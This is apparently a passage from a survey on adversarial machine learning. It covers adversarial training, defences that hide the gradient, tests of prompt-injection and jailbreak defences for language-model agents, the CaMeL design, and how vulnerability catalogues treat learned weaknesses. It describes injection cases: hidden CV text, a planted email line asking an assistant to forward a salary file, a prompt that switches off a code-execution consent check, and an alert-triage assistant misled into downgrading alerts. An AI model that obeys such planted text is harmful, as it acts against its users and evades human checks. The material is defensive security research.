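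Prompt injection is a simple trick, so attackers' preference for simple tricks is no reason to worry less about it. The applicant who hides a line in a CV needs only a sentence in white type, not a gradient, a surrogate model or any programming.

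## Tests of defences: why fixes are partial

The obvious defence against computed attacks is to include them in the training data, which is called adversarial training. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits in 2014. Their ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of the attacked digits, and adversarial training cut this to 17.9%. The test used the same one-step attack as the training, so a stronger attack might have fooled the network more often.

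### Training against the worst case

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as one problem that contains both the attacker and the developer:

$$\min_{w}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}\ \ell\big(f_w(x_i+\delta_i),\, t_i\big)$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem from the first section. The outer minimum is the training problem of finding weights that keep the loss low even under attack. If training brought the loss close to zero for every allowed change, no attack within the budget could succeed on the training inputs.

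Nobody can solve this exactly for a large network, so the procedure alternates between two steps. Projected gradient descent first alters a batch of training inputs while the weights stay fixed. An ordinary training step then adjusts the weights using the altered inputs and their correct answers.

In one round on the two-patch network, with second-layer weights at 1.048 and −0.994, the worst change turns (0.5, 0.2) into (0.4, 0.3). Both intermediate units equal 0.5 there, and the output is 0.03 when it should be 1. The gradient is −0.97 for each of the two weights, so a step of size 0.1 moves them to 1.145 and −0.897. The output at (0.4, 0.3) rises to 0.12, whereas the ordinary training step in the first section raised it only from 0 to 0.03. The answer is still no, so training must continue, with a new attack at each step because the worst input moves. After five such steps, the highest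 loss is at (0.6, 0.1), where the output has overshot to 1.59.

Adversarial training is only as good as the attack used to generate its training examples. When Mądry and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method with large perturbations, the networks learned to handle the narrow set of examples it produced but had no resistance to attacks with many steps. Projected gradient descent was more dependable. The researchers ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several pictures, and the final losses for each picture were nearly the same. They took this as evidence that other gradient attacks wouldn't find inputs with much higher losses, although they couldn't rule out a few isolated ones.

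The network also has to be bigger. Some small networks that could learn to classify clean digits gave the same answer to every picture after adversarial training, because they couldn't fit the more complicated boundary that robustness requires.

With a large enough network and a budget of 0.3 per pixel, the results on digits were good. The network got 98.8% of clean digits right, 95.6% under a one-step attack, 93.2% under a 40-step attack, and 89.3% under a 100-step attack from 20 different starting points. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, with changes of up to 8 brightness steps out of 255, accuracy under attack was only 45.8%. Clean accuracy was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same design after ordinary training.

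### The price of robust accuracy

These figures have improved a great deal since 2017. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 robust classifiers from the public leaderboard RobustBench with ordinary ones. The leaderboard measures robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Its most robust models had these results:

| Pictures | Largest change per number (out of 255) | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | Clean accuracy of the best ordinary model |
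|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 4 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

Most classifiers process far more ordinary pictures than attacked ones, so accuracy on ordinary pictures matters. On CIFAR-10, the most robust model makes about 13 times as many mistakes on ordinary pictures as the best ordinary model. That comparison is a little unfair to adversarial training, because the best ordinary models also have newer designs. When Bunzel matched each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design, the robust models were less accurate on ordinary pictures by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

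The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, and the list leaves out at least one better result. The survey *Adversarial Training* (2024) lists an ImageNet model with a robust accuracy of 71.0% and a clean accuracy of 83.9%. The model's developers trained it on a much larger collection of pictures from the web.

The other drawback of adversarial training is the computing power it needs. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, calculate that with the usual ten-step attack, each training step takes nine times as much computation. Even on CIFAR-10, whose pictures are only 32 by 32 pixels and fall into ten classes, their best model needed more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations to reach a robust accuracy of 73.7%. Its training pictures came mostly from an image generator.

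Bartoldson and colleagues also trained models of many sizes on different amounts of data and extrapolated from the results. They predict that robust accuracy will level off at about 90%, and that getting there with current methods would take roughly $10^{30}$ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest AI chips of the time. An extrapolation across nine powers of ten can easily be far off, but this one suggests that larger models and more data won't be enough by themselves.

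The missing 10% was partly a fault in the test. Three of the researchers and GPT-4 examined the 2,629 attacked pictures that the team's best model had got wrong, and judged that 727 no longer fitted their labels. In some, the attack had blurred the object beyond recognition, and in others it had produced a fairly clear picture of something else, such as a horse that had come to look like another animal. Without these pictures, the model's robust accuracy was 79.5%. The human panel was very small and came from the research team, but the finding suggests that a limit of 8 brightness steps doesn't always stop an attack from changing what a tiny picture shows, so a network that scored 100% on this test would be mislabelling some of the pictures.

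Robust accuracy also holds only for the stated budget. The digit network's accuracy dropped sharply when Mądry and colleagues made the changes slightly larger than in training. Unlike a certificate, robust accuracy depends on which attacks the testers ran, so a stronger attack can only lower it.

### Defences that hide the gradient

Adversarial training is slow, and researchers have proposed many cheaper defences. Some of them seemed to work only because they broke the attack.

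Suppose a developer adds a step to the two-patch network that rounds each brightness to the nearest tenth. A tiny change to the input now usually has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero and the fast gradient sign method has no direction to follow. A tester who relied on that method would report perfect robustness. But rounding leaves (0.4, 0.3) unchanged, and the network still outputs no. An attacker can find this input by calculating the gradient as if the rounding step weren't there, which gives the same direction as before, and then running the complete system to check the result.

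Randomness can also hide gradients. If the system shrinks or shifts each picture by a random amount, the gradient from a single run is mostly noise, but an attacker can average the gradients from many runs to reduce that noise. In the malware detectors that Biggio and colleagues attacked, the gradients were hidden by accident.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations, one of the field's main conferences, and found that seven relied on hidden gradients. Their attacks broke six of the seven completely and the seventh partially. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues was one of the two that didn't hide the gradient, and its results held up.

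After this, researchers who proposed a defence were expected to test it with an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence. Two years later, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), by Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Mądry, examined 13 newer defences that had withstood their inventors' own adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues got past all 13, mostly with simpler attacks fitted more carefully to each defence.

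Some results show that an attack failed only because it was weak. If a one-step attack does more damage than a many-step attack with the same limit on changes to the image, the many-step attack must have got stuck. If an attack that doesn't use the model's weights beats one that does, the gradient is probably misleading. Mądry and colleagues cite an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. A change of 0.5 is enough to turn every picture into the same plain grey, which no classifier can label correctly except by luck, so the attack must have missed a very easy way to fool the classifier.

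Transfer attacks can also mislead testers because the tests usually build the attack on an ordinary surrogate, even when the target has had adversarial training. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) ran nine attacks against 181 image classifiers and found that defended surrogates work better against defended targets. The usual test can understate the loss of accuracy by a factor of up to 3.73, though the typical difference was smaller. Even the least effective defended surrogate lowered the accuracy of defended models more than ordinary surrogates did, by an average of 4.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 1.7 on ImageNet.

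Fenaux and colleagues conclude that a company may gain some security by not revealing whether its model has a defence. That seems right as practical advice, but secrecy is a poor basis for a test. Security engineers normally assume that the attacker knows the design, because designs leak and are hard to replace once they have.

Partial defences are common in conventional software too. Modern operating systems load the parts of a program at unpredictable addresses, which would have made it much harder for the 1988 worm to jump to its own code. Attackers have since found ways to discover the addresses first. But the maintainers of `fingerd` could also remove the overflow, and after that no attack that relied on it could work, however good it was. Nobody has found a corresponding change to an image classifier, so its owner has to keep judging whether the attacks used to test it were good enough.

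### Twelve defences for language models

When researchers turned to language models, many went back to testing defences against fixed lists of old attacks. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences more rigorously in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of the defences were meant to stop prompt injection and others to stop jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get a model to break its developer's rules.

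In each automated attack, a program repeatedly proposed texts, tried them on the defended model, scored the results and used the scores to propose better ones. In one version, another language model rewrote the most promising texts. A second used reinforcement learning to train the model that wrote the attacks. A third used gradients, which were less reliable because text consists of separate tokens and can't change by a small amount the way a pixel can. The researchers also held an online contest in which more than 500 people tried to break some of the defences by hand.

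The results for six of the defences against prompt injection were:

| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the document | above 95% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model on examples of injections | 96% |
| PromptGuard | Screens text with a second network | above 90% |
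| PIGuard | Screens text with a second network | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

With a fixed set of attacks, success rates against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had been as low as 1%, and Meta-SecAlign had reported a rate of 2%. On their own, those figures gave the false impression that the problem was nearly solved. The remaining six defences did no better. For instance, reinforcement learning produced jailbreaks that worked 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers, a method that trains a model to resist harmful requests.

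Nasr and colleagues compare the failure of the trained defences with early attempts to defend image models. Training on a fixed set of attacks teaches a model to resist those attacks, but not necessarily new ones. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training worked better because it computed new attacks against the model's current weights at every training step. Doing the same for a language model is much harder, because no automatic attack on text is as fast and dependable as projected gradient descent is on images.

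On a selection of cases that both had tried, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human contestants collectively succeeded every time. Programs find better attacks on image classifiers than any person could, but a language model tested only with automated attacks hasn't yet been tested against the strongest attackers. Passing such a test is therefore weaker evidence of security for a language model than for an image classifier.

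The study doesn't measure how hard it is to break a defence in practice. Nasr and colleagues gave their attacks a great deal of computing power and useful feedback, including the screening networks' confidence scores, which an outsider might not see. They agree that such screens are worth having because they stop careless attackers. A screen might well catch the job applicant who copies a well-known sentence into a CV in white type. The success rates in the table come from different benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the defences.

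A year later, results were similar for agents that operate a web browser. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) built 360 test pages on which a harmless-looking pop-up led to a harmful page or download. The attacker knew how each defence worked but not its weights, and could revise the pop-up as many as ten times after seeing the response. An attack counted as successful only if the agent finished the harmful action, such as typing into a false sign-in page, before the defence raised an alarm. On average, about 92% of attacks succeeded, both against agents that see only a picture of the screen and against agents that also receive a list of the page's buttons and links.

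### When more training examples don't help

Developers often harden an agent by collecting prompt injections that work and training the agent on them. In November 2026, *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues) tested whether a larger collection makes the agent safer, using two automated tools that search for injections, RL-Hammer and PISmith. Both tools attacked the same small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. RL-Hammer broke 33% of the tasks and collected 4,282 working injections, while PISmith broke 69% and collected 7,132.

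He and colleagues then trained one copy of the model on each collection, using reinforcement learning, and tried three new attacks on 40 other tasks. Two of the attacks could revise their text about 250 times per task. The most successful attack hijacked the copy with the smaller collection on 11 tasks and the copy with the larger collection on 19. The researchers repeated the comparison with a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, and with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to copy correct actions:

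| Model and training | Hijacked tasks out of 40, RL-Hammer's collection | Hijacked tasks out of 40, PISmith's collection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 | 8 |

Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, correctly sums this up as agents becoming easier to hijack in three of four tests, but only the first row shows a large difference. Even a gap of 11 to 19 could be partly chance with 40 tasks. For Llama, the two collections were almost the same size, at 1,671 and 1,783 injections, so those rows are weak evidence about the effect of having more injections. The experiment also compares agents that had both been trained on injections, so it doesn't show that either became easier to hijack than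 an untrained agent.

The likely explanation, still useful to anyone who trains agents this way, is that a search tool earns its reward most easily by rewording a trick that already works, such as telling the agent that its task is finished. Thousands of successful attacks may then contain only a few ideas. To count the ideas, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each injection worked and grouped similar descriptions. By this measure, both tools soon stopped finding anything that helped to explain a separate set of attacks.

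Their own tool, PIPETTE, gives an extra reward for a successful injection that the known tricks don't explain. It collected 8,299 injections from Qwen3-4B, more than either of the others. The new attacks hijacked the resulting agent on 8 tasks when it was trained with reinforcement learning and on 1 when it was trained with supervised fine-tuning. More examples evidently do no harm when they are varied.

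An agent can also become harder to hijack by becoming less useful. After supervised fine-tuning on RL-Hammer's collection, Llama completed only 15% of ordinary tasks, down from 40%. The trained model may have learned to give up whenever a document contained anything that looked like an instruction. Image classifiers similarly lose accuracy on clean images when they are defended against attacks. A low attack success rate therefore means little unless the agent can still complete ordinary tasks. PIPETTE's full training method largely avoided the drop in task completion by also teaching the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request.

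With the full method, the most successful search hijacked Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model, on 5% of the 40 tasks, down from 70% before training. For gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the rate fell from 92.5% to 10%. The initial rate is striking because OpenAI had already trained this model to put the developer's and user's instructions above those in documents. However, the tasks were hard cases. According to Zorz, the researchers chose tasks on which simple attacks had already worked against an unprotected Qwen3-4B.

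PIPETTE's low attack success rates need the same caution as the ones that Nasr and colleagues overturned. The searches used a small model to write the attacks and had no instructions aimed specifically at PIPETTE. Results for another defence, Meta-SecAlign, show how much the strength of the attack can matter. The search by He and colleagues hijacked a model with that defence on at most 12.5% of tasks, while Nasr and colleagues succeeded 96% of the time. He and colleagues' search had hijacked the same model on only 17.5% of tasks when it had no defence. Most of the apparent safety therefore came from the weak attack or from the model's limited abilities, since an agent that often fails at its user's tasks will often fail at the attacker's too.

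### Limiting what a misled model can do

All the defences described so far try to prevent the model from being misled. The alternative, which David C recommends, is to limit what a misled model can do. The simplest way is to remove abilities that the job doesn't need. An assistant that summarises web pages can't leak a user's email if it has no access to the email.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes CaMeL, a more ambitious version for agents that need several abilities at once. CaMeL uses two language models. One sees the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out, but never sees any documents. The other reads the documents but can't use any tools.

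Suppose a user asks, "Send Monday's minutes to the address in Priya's last email." The first model might write this program:

```
message = last_email(sender="Priya")
address = read_with_second_model("Which address does she give?", message)
minutes = find_file("Minutes, Monday")
send_email(to=address, attachment=minutes)
```

An ordinary interpreter then runs the program line by line. It fetches Priya's email and passes it to the second model. Suppose an attacker has inserted a sentence into the email, perhaps through a quoted reply, telling the assistant to forward the company's salary file. The second model may be completely misled, but it can only return a value for `address`. No line of the program refers to the salary file, and nothing in the email can add a line.

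The attacker can still try to make the second model return an address of the attacker's choice. CaMeL therefore labels each value with its source and with the people who may see it, and the interpreter checks these labels against written rules before it uses a tool. One rule might allow a document to be sent only to people who already have access to it. If the attacker's address isn't among theirs, the interpreter stops and asks the user. The user may click "yes" without looking, especially if asked often.

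This works for the same reason as a parameterised query, because CaMeL fixes the program before the second model reads the email. The guarantee comes from the interpreter, which is conventional software with a clear specification, so it doesn't depend on how persuasive the planted text is. An adaptive attacker gains nothing by rewording the text if no wording can add a step. CaMeL's developers still have to write the right rules, and the interpreter can have bugs.

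Setting the program in advance makes some tasks difficult. If the user says, "Do what Priya asks in her email", the first model can't write the program without knowing what she asks. In the original tests, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard set of office and travel tasks for agents, compared with 84% for a system without the defence. A later test used smaller models on 97 AgentDojo tasks. With Qwen3-4B, the agent completed 56 tasks with CaMeL and 60 without it. With Llama-3.1-8B, it completed 40 with CaMeL and 39 without, so any loss there was too small to measure.

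CaMeL reduced the share of users' tasks that the Qwen agent completed by more when documents contained injections, from 44% to 37%, but it also cut the attackers' success rate from 33% to 1.7%. The few remaining successes may have come from planted text that changed a value in a step the program already contained. The test used only fixed attacks, but this limitation matters much less for actions that the program rules out than it does for a trained defence.

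CaMeL protects the user against wrong actions far better than against wrong answers. If the user asks for a summary of Priya's email, the program fetches the email and has the second model summarise it. A sentence planted in the email can make the summary false without breaking any rule about tools. The user may then act on the summary, for example by going to a meeting at the wrong time or paying a false invoice.

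The recruiter's CV screener has the same problem. Its program would have the second model read the CV and return a score, which the hidden sentence could still raise. Ordinary code can check that the score is a whole number from 1 to 10, but nobody has a rule for checking whether the applicant deserves it.

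## Vulnerability records and surveys: how these weaknesses compare with software bugs

When somebody finds an overflow in a server program, they usually tell the vendor, the vendor writes a patch, and the flaw gets a CVE identifier, which administrators look up to see whether their version needs the fix. Security specialists built this process around flaws in particular products. Since 2020, several groups have tried to apply it to weaknesses that neural networks learn, and the places where it fails help show how the two kinds of flaw differ.

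### A warning without a vendor

On 19 March 2020 CERT/CC published vulnerability note VU#425163. CERT/CC usually uses these notes to tell a product's users what is wrong and which version to install, but in this one it named no product. It called the problem "a vulnerability in the algorithm" and said that anyone who can influence what a neural network classifies can force it to make mistakes of their choosing, after seconds to weeks of computing on ordinary machines. Its examples were doctored speech recordings, printed spectacle frames that fool face recognition, and the road stickers that steered a Tesla into another lane.

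CERT/CC notified no vendors and knew of no "specific practical solution". Its advice has held up well. It recommended adversarial training, which makes attacks harder but doesn't guarantee safety, and the usual layers of protection around any software. It also warned that defences that only preprocess the input or hide the gradient fail against an informed attacker.

The note's formal statement is too strong, though. According to it, an attacker can get any label with a change smaller than "some arbitrary" ε, which is false if ε can be as small as one likes. The two-patch network gives the same answer for every picture within 0.03 of the stop-sign picture, and one of the certified CIFAR-10 networks withstands every change of up to 2 brightness steps on 66% of test pictures.

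The note also attributes the weakness to gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, but it seems to come more from the data and from what training rewards. In the cat-and-dog example, the fragile weights were the most accurate ones for ordinary pictures, so any training method that found them would have produced the same weakness. Adversarial training also uses gradient descent, and it produces sturdier networks.

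### What a CVE number would have done

Spring and colleagues, three of whom had helped write the note, then asked what would happen if the flaw received a CVE identifier. When US government rules require agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, "known" usually means listed in the national database, which accepts only flaws with an identifier. Many companies have similar policies. If a flaw that nobody can patch received an identifier, these agencies and companies would have an open item for an unknown length of time.

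The flaw was also awkward to rate. The standard severity scale, CVSS, runs from 0 to 10 and is scored for the reasonable worst case. An attacker might reach the neural network over the internet, automate the attack, and need neither a login nor any help from the victim. The network might also control something larger, such as a car that could crash. Under those assumptions the score is 10.0. Spring and colleagues did not believe this score and suspected that the scale was unsuitable. The scale seems to assume a product with a known use. If the same classifier only sorts holiday photographs, and a wrong label counts as a minor loss of integrity, the formula gives 5.3. On the note itself, the severity fields are blank and the score is 0.

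The rules of the time favoured assigning an identifier. They distinguished functions that programmers can use safely from those that nobody can. Decimal numbers can be handled safely, so each product with a vulnerability caused by careless handling gets its own identifier. Nobody knew a safe way to train a network by gradient descent, so a single identifier would have covered every network trained that way. The identifier for collisions in the MD5 fingerprint algorithm was a precedent.

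Many of CERT/CC's analysts nevertheless preferred to list the problem as a general type of weakness. No one is responsible for gradient descent in the way a standards body is responsible for MD5, and some networks never receive input from an attacker. Spring and colleagues recommended neither course.

They also considered assigning identifiers to individual trained models. Their example was a T-shirt with a printed pattern that hides its wearer from two popular person detectors. A record for one model and one attack can include specific advice, such as switching to infrared cameras, since a heat pattern is much harder to make than a printed one. But every published model would have an open record from its first day. Apple may already have received an identifier of roughly this kind in 2019, for a flaw in Face ID that it fixed by "improving Face ID machine learning models", without giving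 details.

### How the catalogues treat the weakness now

Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, organisations that assign identifiers may not refuse one solely because a product uses machine learning, and they should assign one whether or not a fix exists. They may treat a product with an implanted backdoor as vulnerable. But every record must name at least one affected product, which is still an obstacle to registering a flaw in gradient descent itself.

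One rule excludes a large group of attacks. Under this rule, getting past an "inherently imperfect" detection method should not count as a vulnerability unless the method is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. A spam message that gets past a learned filter is therefore not normally given a vulnerability number. The same presumably applies to a prompt injection that gets past a screening network, although one could argue, based on tests of defences, that some of those networks are fundamentally ineffective.

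The CWE, MITRE's list of weakness types, has had an entry for adversarial inputs, CWE-1039, since 2018. The April 2026 version of the entry, *Inadequate Detection or Handling of Adversarial Input Perturbations in Automated Recognition Mechanism*, also covers chatbots and language models. MITRE allows the entry to be used in vulnerability records only after careful review, partly because the list has no narrower types beneath it.

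Parts of the entry are outdated. It attributes the weakness to insufficient training data and testing, but Ilyas and colleagues found that networks learn fragile patterns because those patterns are useful. One remedy it suggests is transforming inputs before classification, the sort of preprocessing that CERT/CC had warned about six years earlier.

In the same month, MITRE added a wider list, *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*. Only four of its 17 types are specific to AI: adversarial inputs, prompt injection, failure to check a model's output, and badly chosen settings for running a model. The other 13, such as missing permission checks, are familiar from ordinary software. According to MITRE, many public reports of AI vulnerabilities describe ordinary weaknesses like these. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* record the same view from its AI working group, which found that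 most issues arise in applications that use models, not in the models themselves.

The 2025 taxonomy from the US standards institute, by Vassilev and colleagues, classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. It does not track flaws in particular products, so a security team can use it to plan tests but not to check whether its own classifier needs an update.

### Three records and a toolkit

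Very few vulnerability records use the entry for adversarial inputs. GCVE's *Inadequate Detection or Handling of Adversarial Input Perturbations in Automated Recognition Mechanism*, a page in a public vulnerability database, lists three:

| Product | What an attacker could do | Severity | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco network security products (2023) | Get file transfers past inspection | 5.8 | Affected versions listed |
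| Windows Hello, Microsoft's biometric login (2025) | Impersonate someone at the computer | 5.1 | Fixed in new Windows builds |
| AiDex, an application with a chatbot (2025) | List other users' credentials through the chatbot | 9.3 | Fixed in version 1.7 |

The Cisco record gives the cause as a flaw in the module that handles one file-transfer protocol, which sounds like an ordinary coding error filed under the wrong type. That leaves two records, compared with more than 11,000 research papers in less than four years. The count understates how common the weakness is, because researchers usually publish attacks as papers without notifying a vendor, and prompt injections have their own CWE entry.

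Both remaining records report a fix, but neither explains what changed, so they don't show that anyone can patch the weakness in the model itself. AiDex's developers could have solved the problem by cutting the chatbot off from the stored credentials, without making the model any harder to mislead.

An August 2026 record in GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* describes a flaw in Amazon Strands Agents Tools, a toolkit for building AI agents. One of its tools asks a person for consent before running Python code. A crafted prompt could make the agent call this tool through a second one, which passed along a setting that turned off the consent request. Although the record classifies the flaw as prompt injection, the missing check was in ordinary code. Amazon's fix in version 0.8.5 should restore the consent request, but a prompt can still make the model try to run the code.

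NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that this pattern should be the rule. NVIDIA reasons that a model that mislabels an altered picture is applying its weights as trained, so the fault lies in the application that let the picture through. It compares this to SQL injection, where the database works correctly and the fault is in the program that built the command. NVIDIA makes one exception, for deliberately backdoored models, because the poisoned weights are a specific file that people can track.

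The argument fits the Amazon case well. It is weaker for altered pictures, because a programmer can prevent SQL injection with a parameterised query but has no equally dependable way to recognise an adversarial picture. NVIDIA also writes that CVE identifiers exist to track "discrete, fixable weaknesses", which conflicts with the rule that the lack of a fix is no reason to withhold an identifier. NVIDIA publishes models itself, so it would benefit from a policy that kept them out of the database.

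Coding errors can also be mistaken for learned weaknesses. Stevens, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Summoning Demons*, looked for such errors with a fuzzer, a tool that tries a huge number of altered inputs and reports which ones crash a program. They modified a face-detection program to crash whenever it found no face, then started the fuzzer on a photograph of a face. The fuzzer produced a picture that still clearly showed a face, but the program failed to detect it because of a bug in the code that turns an image file into pixels. They found seven bugs in four programs, and three of the bugs received CVE identifiers.

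Someone who saw only that picture and the wrong answer would probably have called it an adversarial example. A simple check is to decode the file with a different library and give the resulting pixels to the same network. If the network then finds the face, the fault was in the decoder.

### Four proposed differences

In *Securing AI*, a Georgetown University policy brief, Lohn and Hoffman (2022) proposed four ways that machine-learning vulnerabilities tend to differ from traditional software vulnerabilities. They expected exceptions to each, and enough evidence has since appeared to check the proposed differences.

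**Patches are harder to make.** Lohn and Hoffman describe the winning entry in a contest to protect image classifiers. Its accuracy fell from 79% to 62%, it needed extra training on more than a billion images, and attacks still worked more than half the time. They also mention a bug that OpenAI noticed in its language model GPT-3 but did not fix, because retraining would have cost an estimated $4.6 million.

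Defending a model now sacrifices less accuracy than it did. The best ImageNet model in the previous section was more accurate on ordinary pictures and still got most attacked ones right, although the test was not the same as in the contest. Vendors have also blocked particular attacks within months, as Microsoft did with the routes out of Copilot. They still have no fix that stops the whole class of attacks, so this difference has held up best of the four.

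**Many systems will stay vulnerable.** A vendor may leave a known weakness unfixed because no full fix exists, retraining costs too much, or a fix would lower accuracy or make another attack easier. Lohn and Hoffman describe a defence that stops attackers from hiding a tank in a picture but makes it easier to add one that isn't there. They compare systems left vulnerable to software that its maker no longer supports, such as Windows XP, which some computers in British hospitals were still running when the WannaCry worm struck in 2017.

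Attackers in the public contests succeeded against every agent. But the comparison with Windows XP is imperfect, because XP could have been repaired all along, and Microsoft released a patch within about a day of the outbreak. Neural networks with a narrow, exact task are also an exception, because verification tools can determine what the aircraft collision-avoidance networks will do.

**A vulnerability may affect only one user.** A phone that adapts its face recognition to its owner has a slightly different neural network from every other phone, so a picture that fools one phone may not fool another. A security team therefore can't tell from a version number which users are at risk.

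Later evidence mostly points the other way, and of the four proposed differences, this one looks the weakest today. Hundreds of millions of people now use the same few commercial models, and Jia and colleagues misled five of those models with pictures they had computed on public ones. Conventional exploits can also fail on some systems that share the same bug. The 1988 worm's overflow attack took over only one kind of computer and just crashed `fingerd` on another that had the same faulty line.

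**Published exploits are of little practical use.** Lohn and Hoffman argued that attacks on machine learning were unreliable and usually assumed access that a real attacker would have to gain first. A pattern painted on a missile launcher has to work from every angle, because one clear view can reveal the launcher. In the tests on commercial cars, most published attacks on traffic signs did much worse than in the original papers, which supports their argument.

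The claim no longer holds up well for language models. Lohn and Hoffman wrote in March 2022, eight months before the release of ChatGPT. A prompt injection is text that anyone can copy into a web page, an email or a CV. The attack on Grok worked in about 40% of attempts, which is enough for an attacker who can expose many users to the page.

To Lohn and Hoffman, publishing working attacks on models seemed less risky than publishing attacks on ordinary software, because criminals could do little with them, and security teams need them to test their own models. That still makes sense for a sticker that fools one classifier in good light. But a working injection against an assistant with access to people's email should be reported privately, with time for the vendor to respond. Even then, the flaw may remain. Adversa could still reproduce the Grok leak eleven weeks after reporting it.

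*Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023) lists four differences between these weaknesses and software bugs, drawn up by a workshop of specialists. Two of them, the cost of retraining and weaknesses specific to one version of a model, largely repeat the earlier list. The other two are that weaknesses depend on the training data in ways that are hard to predict, and that people often can't agree on what counts as a weakness. For example, someone who wears sunglasses in front of a face-recognition camera may be attacking it or may just be shielding their eyes from the sun.

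The agreement between the two lists is weaker evidence than it seems, because a fairly small group of people has shaped this part of the literature. Lohn worked on both lists, and Spring, who helped write the CERT/CC note and the 2020 thought experiment, was another of the workshop's organisers.

### Whether practitioners are prepared

Lohn and Hoffman expected responsibility to shift from vendors to users, who would have to decide whether a model was safe enough for its job. Surveys suggest that many of the people who would decide this are not ready to do so.

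In 2020 Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed people at 28 organisations, 25 of which said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) summarises three later studies. Boenisch and colleagues questioned 72 practitioners and found little awareness of security and privacy threats, because making the system work came first. Mink and colleagues interviewed 21 people and blamed a lack of exposure to the subject and its tools. Bieringer and colleagues found that people in small companies often confused attacks on models with ordinary security problems. This confusion is understandable, because the catalogues often mix the two as well.

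Kakkad and colleagues surveyed 12 professionals, five of whom had come across a vulnerability in a machine-learning project. Five of the eight who had worked with neural networks thought of poisoned training data as the typical attack. Only two thought of altered inputs, which most of the research is about. Respondents with a security background worried more about attacks on machine learning, but a machine-learning background made no clear difference.

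Twelve people are too few to support that last finding. It rests on six statistical tests, three of which gave a result below the usual threshold of 0.05. With the standard correction for six tests, the threshold would be about 0.008, and only a link with a background in privacy would pass. The professionals were volunteers recruited through a conference for women in cybersecurity and a university's alumni board. Some reported percentages can't be right, such as the 95% who had worked with machine-learning algorithms, since 11 out of 12 people would be 92%.

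In a second study, 15 students did two exercises, training a small model on their own sentences and poisoning a chatbot's training data. Afterwards, more of them thought machine learning and security were connected. Nearly all had already taken part in security competitions, so they were not typical students.

The larger interview studies agree, and their finding is believable. But they measure what people know and worry about, not how often attackers succeed. The Microsoft interviews also predate the spread of chatbots. Practitioners today have probably heard of prompt injection, but these studies did not test whether participants could stop it.

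### A comparison of the two kinds of weakness

Testers have had to rethink what counts as proof of an attack. A conventional penetration test, in which a company pays someone to break into its systems, ideally produces a list of steps that anybody can repeat. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Raouf, 2026) describes an assistant that sorts security alerts for a company. An attacker plants text that, when the assistant reads it, causes it to downgrade a serious alert. The alert never reaches a human analyst, even though nobody has stolen a password or entered a server. Because the assistant may behave differently the next time, the tester may have to report a success rate and the conditions of the test. The paper adds that a mistake by the model counts as a successful attack only if a realistic attacker could have caused it and it defeats the system's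 purpose.

The table compares typical cases:

| | Bug in written code | Learned weakness | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | A programmer's mistake or oversight | Fragile patterns in the data, or features that interfere with each other | People plant backdoors in both |
| Location | Often a few lines | Spread over many weights | A flawed design has no single faulty line |
| Specification | Often a rule that a tool can check | Usually labelled examples and human judgement | Collision-avoidance networks have exact rules |
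| Discovery | Reading the code, automated search, unusual inputs | Gradients, automated search, persistent people | A fuzzer can find wrong predictions too |
| Reproducibility | Usually the same result every time | The same for a fixed classifier and input, a success rate for most chatbots | Some bugs depend on timing |
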